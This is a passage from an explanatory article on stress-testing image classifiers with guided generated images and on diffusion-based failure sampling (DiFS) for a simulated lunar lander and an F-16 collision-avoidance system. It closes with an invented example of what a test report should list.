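Low error rates on generated images can also mislead, especially after retraining. Odunlami, Riedlinger and Gottschalk (2026), in *When Does Training on Synthetic Data Provably Work?*, trained a network on correctly labelled generated images and deliberately mislabelled real ones. The network reached an error rate of 0.5% on generated images and 99.25% on real ones, because networks can easily distinguish the two. Normal training would almost certainly not produce such a network. When the researchers trained 90 networks normally on generated images, error rates on generated and real test images were strongly correlated for each generator, with an $R^2$ of up to 0.92. But a classifier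 in a repair loop could still learn to handle generated failures separately, without improving as much on photographs.

A tester needs a random sample of real inputs to estimate the classifier's error rate in use. If 2% of the buses in that sample are in snow and the classifier gets 28% of those wrong, snowy buses add about 0.6 percentage points to its error rate on buses. A tester can learn from guided images that snow may be worth measuring, but can't estimate either percentage from them.

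### Failure probabilities for physical systems

Engineers who test aircraft or robot controllers in simulation have an advantage, because they can specify how likely each disturbance is. In *Diffusion-Based Failure Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems*, Delecki, Schlichting and colleagues (2024) present DiFS, which uses a diffusion model to generate disturbances instead of images. In one test, they added random errors to a simulated lunar lander's readings of its position and tilt, and counted a landing outside the pad as a failure.

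DiFS starts with disturbances drawn from the specified distribution and measures how close each one brings the system to failure. It trains the diffusion model on the more dangerous ones, generates new disturbances and repeats with a stricter threshold. Delecki and colleagues also ran huge numbers of ordinary simulations to estimate the true failure probabilities.

| System | Ordinary simulations | Estimated failure probability | Share of DiFS samples that failed |
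|---|---|---|---|
| Lunar lander | 2 billion | 0.00000056 | 66.7% |
| F-16 system for avoiding ground collisions | 10 million | 0.00011 | 68.7% |

The F-16 system was about 200 times as likely to fail as the lander, but the DiFS samples failed about equally often for both systems. The share of a search's samples that fail is therefore almost useless for judging how dangerous a system is in use.

The failure rate also doesn't measure how many kinds of failure the search has found. Adaptive stress testing, a method based on reinforcement learning, made the lander fail in 91.2% of its samples, but those samples resembled only 3.1% of the known failures. DiFS had a lower failure rate, but its samples resembled 87.6% of the known failures.

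The engineers know the probability of each disturbance, so they could in principle reweight the DiFS samples to estimate the failure probability with fewer simulations. Delecki and colleagues instead took their probabilities from the ordinary simulations. Either estimate depends on the assumed disturbances, so the true probability may be much higher if the lander's real sensors make larger errors than the simulated ones.

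### What to report

Readers can judge a generated failure only if they know how the tester found it and how many other images the tester discarded. The following invented report on school buses includes the main items:

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Classifier under test | ResNet-50, with the exact version of its weights and training data |
| Generator | Stable Diffusion 1.4, "a photo of a school bus", 50 DDIM steps, classifier-free guidance scale 7.5 |
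| Hardness score and guidance weight | Entropy with a weight of 10, chosen using separate starting noises |
| Images generated | 1,000 guided and 1,000 unguided, from the same starting noises |
| Failures | 400 guided and 140 unguided |
| Guided failures with the right label | 300, confirmed by people who did not know the intended class |
| Guided failures that also survive slight noise | 220 |
| Descriptions tested | 12, of which 2 held up on new generated images and 1 on real photographs |
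| Errors on real photographs | 28% of 200 buses in snow and 10% of 200 matched buses |
| Errors on buses in snow after retraining | 12% with generated buses in snow and 25% with ordinary generated buses |

The report should also include the descriptions that failed, since one success out of 12 is weaker evidence than one out of one. It should give results for each class as well. *Beyond Real Data* (2025) found that a generator trained on CIFAR-10 reproduced some classes better than others, which affected how much each class benefited from its images.

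Hayden and colleagues recommend using their method alongside the usual safeguards and deploying a model only if it performs well in regular tests on real data. Those tests should use photographs that were not used to choose the guidance weight, the descriptions or the number of repair rounds.
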